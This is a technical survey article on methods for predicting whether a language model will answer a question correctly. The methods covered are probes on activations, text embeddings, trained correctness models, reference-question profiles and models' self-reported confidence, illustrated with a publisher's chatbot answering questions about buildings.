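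A likely explanation for why MMLU is so much harder to predict is that many of its questions need calculation or several steps of reasoning, and the wording of such a question gives little indication of whether the model will make a mistake. Zhu and colleagues also found a weaker signal on reasoning-heavy benchmarks such as SuperGPQA, which consists of graduate-level questions. Lucky guesses explain only a little of the difficulty. A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, but if it knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest, a predictor that could tell exactly which ones it knows would still have an AUROC of 0.97. The range of subjects should, if anything, make prediction easier, because a probe can improve its predictions just by recognising subjects the target model is weak in.

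The method was robust to changes in the settings used to generate the target model's answers and in how the small model's numbers were combined into one embedding. It was also robust to an imbalance between correct and incorrect answers, which matters for strong models because a chatbot that is right 97% of the time gives only 300 wrong answers to 10,000 questions.

Probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly to another, so Zhu and colleagues recommend them only for questions like those in the training set. The publisher could not expect a probe trained on TriviaQA to work on questions about English civic buildings. It would have to collect graded answers to such questions, though it could reuse the code and data published by Zhu and colleagues.

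### Why a bigger predictor isn't always better

Zhu and colleagues found that a small model's ability to predict a strong model's performance depended less on its size than on *representational compatibility*, meaning how well the small model's embeddings line up with the strong model's successes and failures. The largest open model available may therefore not be the best predictor.

The probe's simplicity helps to explain this. Because it is a weighted sum, it can separate successes from failures only if they tend to lie on different sides of a flat boundary in embedding space. Suppose a small model places questions about famous buildings far from questions about obscure ones, while a larger model places them mainly by country and period. The larger model may contain more facts about architecture, but if the chatbot's errors depend on how obscure a building is, the probe will predict them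 better from the smaller model's embeddings.

How well a small model predicts which questions a chatbot will answer correctly therefore depends on both models, so an operator can't judge this from a leaderboard. The practical approach is to train a probe on each of several small models and keep the one that does best on questions left out of training. This takes little extra work because all the probes can use the same graded answers. The best small model may change when the publisher changes its chatbot.

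### Doing without a language model

Text embeddings are an even simpler option. Commercial and free programs can turn any text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A classifier can use these lists in the same way a probe uses a small model's activations. The baseline predictors in PredictaBoard, by Pacchiardi and colleagues, work this way.

*100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) compared several kinds of text features for predicting which questions GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama models and others would answer correctly. One set of questions covered 22 reasoning datasets, and the other included medicine, law and mathematics. On prompts like those in training, OpenAI's embeddings usually beat older methods such as counting words. On new kinds of prompts, they often did worse than Word2vec, which assigns a fixed list of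 numbers to each word, and overall results were poor. Richer features can evidently make it easier for a classifier to learn the peculiarities of its training set.

Text embeddings don't depend on the target model, so an operator can compute a prompt's embedding once, before choosing a model or deciding how much computation to allow, and use it to compare all the options. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses embeddings to model whether a reasoning model will finish within its output limit and whether its answer will be correct. However, the individual numbers in an embedding have no direct meaning, so none of them can serve as a measure of difficulty.

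*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) showed that a predictor could be tiny, before language-model embeddings became the usual choice. It used a random forest of 100 decision trees, which needs about 1,450 simple comparisons per prediction. The target models were four versions of GPT-3 and 22 Google models. The tasks were data cleaning, such as putting dates or email addresses into a standard format, rather than factual questions. The predictor received simple features of the text, such as whether it starts with a digit or contains an @ sign, and facts about the target model, including its size.

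On the GPT-3 results, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.929 for the probability that GPT-3 assigned to its own output. Both figures are probably somewhat higher because they pool prompts with zero to ten worked examples. The largest GPT-3's accuracy rose from 56% with one example to almost 90% with ten, so a predictor could do well partly by using the number of examples.

Zhou and colleagues then rejected every prompt with an estimated chance of success below 1%. This removed 5,340 prompts, of which GPT-3 would have failed 5,114 and got 226 right. The rule caught 46% of all failures and saved about a fifth of the computation. It would be less impressive as a safeguard, since 31% of the answers that got through were still wrong. The estimated probabilities were also too low for the rejected prompts, 4% of which GPT-3 would have answered correctly.

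A more recent method for closed models has similar requirements. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) obtains accurate, well-calibrated estimates from logistic regression and random forests, but it requires a separate classifier for each dataset and a reference set with close neighbours of each new question. The publisher would therefore need graded questions about similar buildings.

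### Learning from many models' mistakes

All of these predictors would take less work to maintain if one model's record helped to predict another's. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the records of eight models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The version that predicts before an answer exists gives Qwen3-8B the target model's name and the question, and trains it to reply "yes" if that model will be right and "no" if it won't. This training changes Qwen3-8B itself, whereas training a probe leaves the model unchanged. The probability that Qwen3-8B gives to "yes" is the prediction.

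The table gives results on MMLU for one of the eight targets, Llama3.1-8B.

| What the predictor receives | AUROC, trained on this target's record | AUROC, trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

Other models' records helped in every case. One reason is that models tend to fail on many of the same questions. Another may be that eight labels per question average out some of the luck in a single label. Calibration was also good. For predictions made from the question alone, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 0.02 to 0.03.

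These AUROCs are higher than the 0.643 that Zhu and colleagues got on MMLU, but the comparison isn't fair because the target models differ and Xiao and colleagues had theirs write full answers instead of only choosing an option. Retraining the small model may also extract more from a question than a probe can.

A large model seems to predict another model's success almost as well as that model predicts its own. When Xiao and colleagues trained two models to predict success from the question alone, Llama3-70B had an AUROC of 0.747 for its own answers, and Qwen2.5-72B had 0.753 for Llama's. Qwen did somewhat better on its own answers (0.763) than Llama did on Qwen's (0.732). These AUROCs are better evidence that the predictors learned anything about individual questions than accuracy, which Xiao and colleagues emphasise. The two predictors of Llama were 77.6% and 78.2% accurate, but Llama answers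 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success every time would be just as accurate.

These tests mostly match predictors with targets of similar size, so they provide little evidence on whether a small model can predict, from the question alone, what a much larger one will get right. Qwen3-8B predicted the two large models' correctness well, with AUROCs of 0.849 for Llama3-70B and 0.840 for Qwen2.5-72B, but in that test it was given their full responses.

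The same caution applies to the most striking results on new models. With full responses, the general predictor had an AUROC of 0.876 for Phi-3-mini and 0.877 for Qwen3-32B, although it had trained on neither. These scores were at least as high as those of predictors trained on those models' own records. The general predictor also ranked answers to TriviaQA well after training only on MMLU. Its probabilities on TriviaQA were off by 0.105 on average, but recalibrating them with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

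A predictor that is given a model's response can check it against its own knowledge, whichever model wrote it. Before the response exists, a predictor given just the name of an unfamiliar model can only estimate how hard the question is for models in general. To do better, it needs evidence about what that model can do.

### A hundred questions for a new model

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo supply that evidence with a short test. They choose about 100 *reference questions* from a set that earlier models have already answered, and describe each model by its string of passes and failures on them. They then train a predictor on the earlier models' full records:

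*a(m, x)* = *F*(*g(m)*, *f(x)*)

Here *g(m)* is model *m*'s 100 results, *f(x)* describes the new question and *F* is the trained classifier. One useful *f(x)* was the question's similarity to each reference question. If the Halifax question closely resembles three reference questions about town halls and the new chatbot failed all three, the predictor can lower its estimate that the chatbot will answer correctly, even if no earlier model had that weakness.

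To make the test hard, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained predictors on results from older OpenAI models and used them to predict four versions of GPT-4. In a second experiment, they trained on models from various companies and predicted Claude and Llama models. On familiar kinds of questions, a predictor that combined other models' results with 100 from the new model did almost as well as one trained on thousands. It also matched or beat predictors that used only those 100 results or none from the new model. Using more than 100 reference questions helped little, and choosing them at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

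No method was reliably best on kinds of questions left out of training. Methods that ignored the new model's results, or used only those results, sometimes beat the combined method, though usually when every method did badly. A short test can replace most of the labels needed for a new model, but not those needed for a new kind of question.

*EmbedLLM* (2024) instead represents each model as a list of numbers, trained so that combining the list with a question's embedding predicts whether the model will be right. The comparison method looked up how the model had done on the most similar past questions. EmbedLLM's advantage over this method grew with the number of training questions.

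Such descriptions don't need a full record of answers. *From the Zoo to the BULLPEN* (Ro, Cui and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) profiled 260 open models, then cut the number of questions from 24,118 to 400. A method using only right and wrong answers kept 83% of its predictive performance, and methods that also used the text of the answers kept at least 91%. These methods predicted traits of whole models, such as how often they refuse, so the percentages don't show how well 400 questions would work for predicting single answers.

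### What the labels cost

The methods differ most in how many graded answers they need from a new target model.

| Method | Graded answers from a new target | Other records needed | Target models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a small model (Zhu and colleagues) | A training set for each target and kind of question | None | Two black-box models |
| Text embeddings (Pacchiardi and colleagues) | About 2,400 to 21,000 for training | None | GPT-4, Claude and Llama models |
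| Random forest (Zhou and colleagues) | Not tested on a new target | 194,000 training records from 26 models | GPT-3 and Google's BIG-G models |
| Retrained Qwen3-8B, one target (Xiao and colleagues) | About 10,000 | None | Open models, 3 to 72 billion parameters |
| Retrained Qwen3-8B, many targets (Xiao and colleagues) | None in tests with full responses | About 10,000 for each of eight models | The same, plus two new models |
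| Reference questions (Pacchiardi and colleagues) | About 100 | Thousands for each earlier model | GPT-4, Claude and Llama models |

The larger training sets may not be necessary. When Pacchiardi and colleagues cut the training set for their reasoning questions from about 20,000 examples to 3,000, the AUROC barely changed in most of their tests.

The publisher would probably spend little on running the chatbot on a few thousand questions. The main expense is assembling questions that resemble what its editors ask and having someone establish the right answers. The publisher can reuse those questions and answers whenever it changes chatbot, and another AI model can do the grading, so a method that needs 100 graded answers instead of 3,000 saves less than one might expect. The saving is larger for a company that has to choose among dozens of models, or whose supplier replaces its model every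 few weeks.

The named target models in these studies are all well behind today's frontier, so a publisher that uses a current model should expect to collect its own graded answers, and probably more of them than these studies used.

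## Do a model's internal activations show what it will get right?

The travel publisher had to rely on a small open model because it can't use its chatbot's activations. Those should be a better guide than another model's, since they come from the network that has to produce the architect's name. But they also contain a lot of information about the question, such as its subject and how famous the building is, which another model can represent just as well.

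### What a model computes before it writes

A model's activations include a list of numbers for each word fragment, or *token*, in the prompt. Each layer of the model in turn revises every token's list using the lists of earlier tokens. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and uses 2,048 numbers for each token at every layer.

A token can draw only on what came before it, so the list for "designed" in "Who designed Halifax Town Hall?" contains nothing about Halifax. Only the last token can draw on the whole question. The network converts that token's final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the first word of the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) calls this single pass over the prompt the *prefill*. When it ends, a program can copy the last token's activations from any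 layer, before the model has written any of the answer.

A probe's accuracy can depend on which tokens' activations it reads. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict which multiple-choice option a model would pick. On one dataset, probes on tokens from the first quarter of the question did little better than chance, and accuracy jumped at the final tokens.

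### P(IK), a trained estimate of "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) built an early predictor of this kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Its output, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer. They asked a model each TriviaQA question 30 times, with some randomness in its replies. If the model was right 20 times, the predictor's training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Repeated attempts give a much better estimate of the model's chance of success than the single attempt that most later studies use.

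They then added a small extra output to the model that turns the last token's activations into a probability. They trained the whole model along with this output, so P(IK) is not a probe in the usual sense.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and was very well calibrated. With no further training, the same predictor had an AUROC of 0.928 on simple arithmetic but only 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Its probabilities on new tasks were often badly off, usually too low. Training it on three more kinds of task, none of them GSM8K, raised its AUROC on GSM8K to 0.752.

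P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source. The model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. A system like the publisher's could score a question again after a web search to see whether the pages had helped.

### From two averages to a score

The simplest kind of probe needs only two averages. Take the last-token activations from one layer for many graded questions. Let *μ*₊ be the average for the questions the model answered correctly and *μ*₋ the average for those it got wrong. The direction from the wrong average to the correct one is

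*w* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋

and the point halfway between them is

*μ* = ½(*μ*₊ + *μ*₋)

For a new question with activations *h*, subtract the midpoint and measure how far the result lies along *w*:

score(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*.

Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (2, 1) for correct answers and (0, 1) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (2, 0), its length is 2 and the midpoint is (1, 1). A new question has activations (1.5, 3). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (0.5, 2), the dot product with *w* is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 1, and dividing by 2 gives a score of 0.5. On this scale the correct average scores 1 and the wrong average −1, so the new question is halfway between the midpoint and the correct average. Its second activation, 3, is unusually high but doesn't affect the score,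 because the second activation has the same average for correct and wrong answers.

The score is a comparison of distances:

‖*h* − *μ*₋‖² − ‖*h* − *μ*₊‖² = 2‖*w*‖ score(*h*)

In the example, the squared distances are 6.25 and 4.25, and their difference, 2, equals 2 × 2 × 0.5. A positive score means the new question's activations are closer to the average for questions the model answered correctly than to the average for those it got wrong.

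This method ignores how the activations scatter around the two averages. Logistic regression can adjust its direction for that scatter, so it can do better when the activations vary more in some directions than in others. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced the activations to a few dimensions and found that comparing distances to two averages came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe. They gave their models finished answers to judge, so the result may not hold when the models see only the question.

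These scores rank questions but are not probabilities, so a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of success.

### Trained on trivia, tested on cities and medals

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, applied this method to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the best layer for each model and used most of the rest to find the direction *w*. Then they tested the same direction on five other sets of questions:

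- the country a city is in, such as Hungerford
- the birth year of a notable person
- the country that won gold in a given Olympic event
- simple arithmetic, such as 5 plus 2
- GSM8K

They compared the probe with two alternatives. The text-embedding predictor learned from the same TriviaQA labels but used OpenAI's embeddings of the question. For the self-report, the model stated its chance of success as a percentage. The table shows the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

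| Questions | Probe | Text embedding | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Birth years | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

This is the only one of the six models whose probe beat the text embedding on TriviaQA. The table's embedding results use logistic regression. With XGBoost, a more flexible classifier, the embeddings beat the probe on TriviaQA for all six models, reaching 0.853 for Llama 3.3 70B.

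Outside TriviaQA, the embedding did much worse. The probe beat it on cities, birth years and arithmetic for every model, and on medals for every model except Qwen 2.5 7B. This is probably because recognising the model's weak subjects helps on TriviaQA, which mixes subjects, but doesn't help distinguish a question about Hungerford from one about any other town. The 0.880 on cities is therefore more impressive than a similar figure on a mixture of subjects.

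Probes for other models also did well on cities, with AUROCs from 0.732 to 0.880. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.680 to 0.825 on birth years and from 0.586 to 0.680 on medals.

No method predicted well which GSM8K problems any of the models would solve, with no AUROC much above 0.6. Even choosing the best layer for GSM8K after the fact raised the AUROC of the 70-billion-parameter model's probe only to 0.625. Whether a model solves a word problem depends on steps it takes after reading the prompt. *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a 2026 paper, likewise found that linear probes lose some predictive power when a model reasons at length.

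A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a usable cut-off. The probe for Llama 3.3 70B, with its direction and cut-off both taken from TriviaQA, classified arithmetic questions as successes or failures with an accuracy of 0.520, little better than chance, despite its AUROC of 0.835. A probe trained on arithmetic reached an accuracy of 0.943. The TriviaQA cut-off carried over well to questions about cities, where accuracy was 0.797, compared with 0.808 for a probe trained on cities.

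The probes already performed robustly when trained on 160 graded questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the full training set of 48,540. Probes for larger models needed fewer examples. If the model behind the publisher's chatbot behaves like these, its supplier could probably build a probe for questions about buildings from a few hundred graded examples.

Early layers gave poor predictions. Predictions improved until around the middle of the network, then levelled off, though the best layer varied by subject. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer on TriviaQA was layer 76 of 80. On arithmetic, layer 32 gave an AUROC of 0.979, well above the 0.835 in the table.

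Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt pressed them for an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues labelled these replies as wrong in training, just like incorrect answers. The questions that led to them still scored lower than the questions the models answered incorrectly, which suggests that the direction reflects something like confidence. Examples from Mistral 7B are consistent with this. The correct birth years with the highest scores were those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of the highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882.

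Ashok and May had less success with multiple-choice questions. Their probes could often predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would decline to answer or break a required format, but not whether it would choose a wrong option. They argue that spotting a wrong answer takes knowledge the model lacks. That can't be true of all factual questions, because probes succeeded with cities and birth years. A model can represent that a name is unfamiliar without knowing the right answer, and multiple-choice questions may depend less on recognising names.

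### How a familiar name differs from an unfamiliar one

Two studies looked for that kind of recognition directly. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) gave models only the name of a subject, in a phrase such as "This document describes Napoleon". They trained a probe called KEEN on the activations at the end of the name, taken from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the network, to predict what share of questions about that subject the model would answer correctly. Their data covered 3,472 subjects, with about five questions on each.

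KEEN's predictions correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. A similar probe predicted the share of true statements in biographies the models wrote, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and are now old. Still, their activations revealed much about how accurate they would be on a subject, such as Napoleon, before anyone asked them a question.

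*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a possible mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few *features* from a large dictionary. Many of these features match a recognisable idea. To find features that track familiarity, they asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

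One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four kinds of subject. The "unknown" feature responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers, much as in the later work on correctness.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the activations to see what these features do. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, far more than it normally did. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The changes were about twice the size of the activations, but the researchers used equally large changes in random directions as a control.

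The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Certain parts of the network, called attention heads, carry information from the tokens of a name to the end of the prompt. They put less weight on unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced that weight even for known names. Kazei reports that in 2025 Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the role of such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model.

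However, a model can recognise a name without being able to answer every question about it. A chatbot's activations for "Halifax Town Hall" are the same whether the editor goes on to ask who designed it or when it opened, but the chatbot may answer only one of these correctly. To look for signs of error on particular questions, Ferrando and colleagues searched the activations just before the answer, leaving out questions the model refused. The best single feature, which is also active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732.

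### Self-knowledge or fame?

Models answer questions about famous people, such as Darwin and Einstein, better because their training data contains more about them. A probe might therefore detect only fame. If so, the publisher could use Wikipedia page views instead, without access to a model's activations.

Gottesman and Geva found that page views predicted accuracy poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.32, about half of KEEN's. This comparison somewhat understates the predictive value of page views, because a few very famous subjects dominate the raw counts. With page views on a logarithmic scale, KEEN's correlation was still higher in every case, but only barely for biographies by Vicuna 13B (0.66 against 0.65).

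The stronger evidence comes from changing what a model knows about subjects without changing how famous they are. Gottesman and Geva trained a Llama 2 model further on Wikipedia articles about selected subjects. KEEN's scores for those subjects rose, while its scores for others tended to fall.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, made a similar comparison with 1,200 Polish people and places, from the obscure to the famous, and 240 invented ones. For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a probe to tell the most famous names from the invented ones, then tested whether its scores also rose steadily with page views among the real names. In models with extra training on Polish text, the average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57. In Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, it was never above 0.11. The page views were the same for every model,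 so the difference must come from the models. Two of the Polish models have published predecessors from before the Polish training, and these had lower correlations, 0.10 compared with 0.28 and 0.19 compared with 0.36.

Brzezinka also found that familiarity predicts errors even after controlling for page views and the type of subject, so fame alone doesn't explain the result. This held in both models tested, one Polish and one from the Qwen3 family.

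A probe could still be detecting features of the question that any capable reader would notice. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) estimates how much such features help predict a model's errors. The study trained one predictor on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and another on the output of a text encoder. The encoder has only 22.7 million parameters, contains very little factual knowledge and has no access to the Llama model. On six sets of questions, the encoder's output alone was enough to predict the Llama model's errors with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83. That predictor could use clues such as the subject, or whether the question offered two options, which makes a lucky guess likely.

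The next table shows the results on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, when Seo and colleagues tested on different subjects from those used in training.

| Target model | Test subjects | Text encoder | Model's own activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Same as in training | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | New | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 70B | Same as in training | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
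| Llama 3 70B | New | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.15 |

On familiar subjects, a probe trained on the activations scores very well but adds little to what the encoder can predict. On new subjects, the probe's score drops to about 0.7, and more of its remaining predictive power seems to come from the model itself. An operator who tests a probe only on familiar subjects will therefore overestimate how well it predicts on new ones and underestimate what the activations contribute.

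Seo and colleagues treat the difference as self-awareness, but this probably goes too far. A tiny encoder contains little information about which towns or scientists are famous. Another large model does contain this information, so a fairer test is to compare a model's own activations with those of a different model of similar ability.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which questions Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B would answer correctly. For each model, they compared a probe trained on its own activations with probes trained on the other models' activations. On the full sets of questions, the probe trained on the model's own activations was consistently better only for Gemma on factual questions, and for none of the models in mathematics. This agrees with what Xiao and colleagues found when they trained one large model to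 predict another.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the models were too alike for the test to show much. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so anything that predicted one model's success mostly predicted the other's. They therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations predicted its success better than the other model's activations did for factual questions, but not for mathematics. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if it came from memory retrieval.

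The advantage was small. In a version of the experiment that also included Qwen3-32B, it was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA, averaged over layers. The published differences imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions. So even the better probe performed close to chance on the questions where self-knowledge would matter most.

Kadavath and colleagues had found much the same in 2022 with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only the second got right. The second model's averages were 0.477 on questions that only it got right and 0.409 on those that only the first got right. Each model's P(IK) reflected its own knowledge a little, but mostly how hard the question was for both models.

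On a broad mixture of questions, the travel publisher therefore probably loses little by using an open model's activations in place of its chatbot's, provided that the open model is about as capable. Most of the models used this way in these tests were similar in size to their targets, but somewhat smaller ones may also do. On the full sets of questions, the best probes on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters predicted Qwen3-32B's successes about as well as its own activations did. A frontier model is probably much further ahead of any small open model than Qwen3-32B is of these. The largest models in the 2026 experiments have 32 billion parameters (Ashuach and colleagues), 14 billion (Brzezinka) and 4 billion (Kazei). Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues went up to 70 billion, but even that model is well behind today's frontier.

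How much a model's activations reveal about what it will get right may also depend on how developers train it. Kazei compared probes with simple predictors based on a question's words, length and subject. For Qwen3-1.7B, activations added at most about 3 percentage points of predictive accuracy on Kazei's own set of questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, they added 21 to 25 points on TriviaQA and on PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. Most of that gain remained when Kazei trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on another. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since activations helped hardly any more for a larger Qwen model. But Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. If that training is the cause, developers could make a model's errors easier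 to predict by teaching it when to refuse.

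## Can the model simply be asked whether it knows?

The travel publisher could skip probes and small models and ask its chatbot, before each question, whether it knows the answer. The publisher can do this with any closed model, and it needs graded answers only to check how far to trust the replies. The method works if the chatbot says yes more often to questions it would get right than to questions it would get wrong.

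### Ways of asking

The simplest way to ask a model whether it knows is with a yes-or-no question. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, gave models a question and asked, "Do you think you can answer this question correctly without any additional information?" Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their probability of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks and separately had them attempt the tasks. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked for ratings from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, ability and effort.

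Researchers score these self-reports with AUROC for how well they rank questions and the Brier score for how accurate the stated probabilities are. They also measure overconfidence, which is the average stated probability minus the success rate. A single yes or no allows only two scores, so it can't rank questions that get the same reply. Asking 20 times with some randomness and using the share of yes replies as the score gives a finer scale but takes more computation.

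Reasoning models can work through a whole task in their hidden reasoning before they estimate their chance of success, and the estimate is then a check on a finished answer rather than a prediction. Barkan and colleagues prevented this on their single-step tasks by setting the reasoning budget to zero.

### How overconfident are the replies?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were clearly overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On easier science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

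Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the kind of question. They asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age the person had reached. The models also stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers compared with the real chance from US life tables. On average, the models overestimated the chance of being within 1 year, stating 34.2% when the real chance was 9.6%, and underestimated the chance of being within 20 years, stating 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

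Stated confidence therefore changes less with difficulty than the success rate does. A conversion fitted to graded questions would have to spread the estimates out, because subtracting a fixed amount from all of them would make those for easy questions less accurate. Rounding is also a problem. The models without reasoning training gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their life-expectancy estimates, so many prompts share a score and an operator has few cut-offs to choose from.

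Those models stated their confidence along with an answer. Barkan and colleagues asked for it beforehand and also found every model overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the programming tasks by their likelihood of success. They cite two earlier studies in which many models were less overconfident before answering than afterwards. In their own tests, more capable models did not generally make better predictions, although successive Claude models did improve. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the most accurate of 15 frontier models was not the best calibrated.

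Overconfidence also leads to bad decisions. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could complete half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated, but those chances were too high. Even after eight contracts, when they could see their own results, every model still predicted success more than half the time. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models, learned to turn down more contracts, and their profits rose.

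Confidence may also be the wrong thing to ask about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. For the closed models, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) on standard tasks and 6.7 points on hard ones. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Effort was most useful for reasoning, while confidence and ability worked best for factual recall. The publisher would therefore gain little by asking its chatbot how much effort a question about an architect takes.

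The models gave those ratings after answering. In a separate test on the hard tasks, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had models reflect first and then decide whether to answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right on 28.2% of tasks when it had to answer them all, and on 32.2% of those it answered when it could decline. That rose to 35.2% when it first considered its confidence and to 39.4% when it first considered the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.2% at best. Its ratings were informative, but it rarely declined the tasks it would have failed. With such a model, an operator would do better to collect the ratings and set a cut-off than to let the model decide when to answer.

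### Does the more confident model do better?

A chatbot asked whether it knows the answer to a question might say yes for famous buildings and no for obscure ones because obscure buildings are hard for every model. Its replies would then be useful without revealing anything about its own knowledge. Moran and Whiting tested for this by comparing models with one another.

Moran and Whiting used 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and six benchmarks covering factual recall, general knowledge, legal contracts, scientific programming and two levels of competition mathematics. The factual recall questions came from SQuAD, a reading test that normally supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question. Moran and Whiting removed the passages so that the models had to answer from memory.

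Suppose chatbot A says it can answer the Halifax question and chatbot B says it can't. If A then gets it right and B gets it wrong, their replies were informative about which model knew the answer. If B is right and A is wrong, the replies were misleading. Both chatbots got the same question, so its general difficulty for models can't explain the difference.

For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting measured how closely differences in the replies matched differences in the results, using Kendall's τ-b, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a perfect inverse relationship. The table shows an invented pair of chatbots on 1,000 questions.

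| | Only A is right | Both right or both wrong | Only B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A says yes | 12 | 80 | 8 |
| Both give the same reply | 80 | 640 | 80 |
| Only B says yes | 8 | 80 | 12 |

On 40 questions, the chatbots differ in both their replies and their results. The chatbot that said yes was right on 24 and wrong on 16. If replies were unrelated to results, the expected split would be 20 and 20. The τ-b for this table is 0.038.

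The real average on the modified SQuAD was 0.037, which Moran and Whiting found statistically significant but very small. They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each reply together with that model's result. This preserves how well each model's replies track its own success but removes any difficulty the models share. The shuffled data gave clearly higher values than the real data, which means the replies mostly track shared difficulty.

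Even the 0.037 doesn't show that models know which questions they themselves can answer. A stronger model may answer yes more often and also be right more often, so it can do well in these comparisons without distinguishing one question from another. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with nearly equal accuracy, the relationship disappeared on SQuAD and every other benchmark except the easier set of competition problems.

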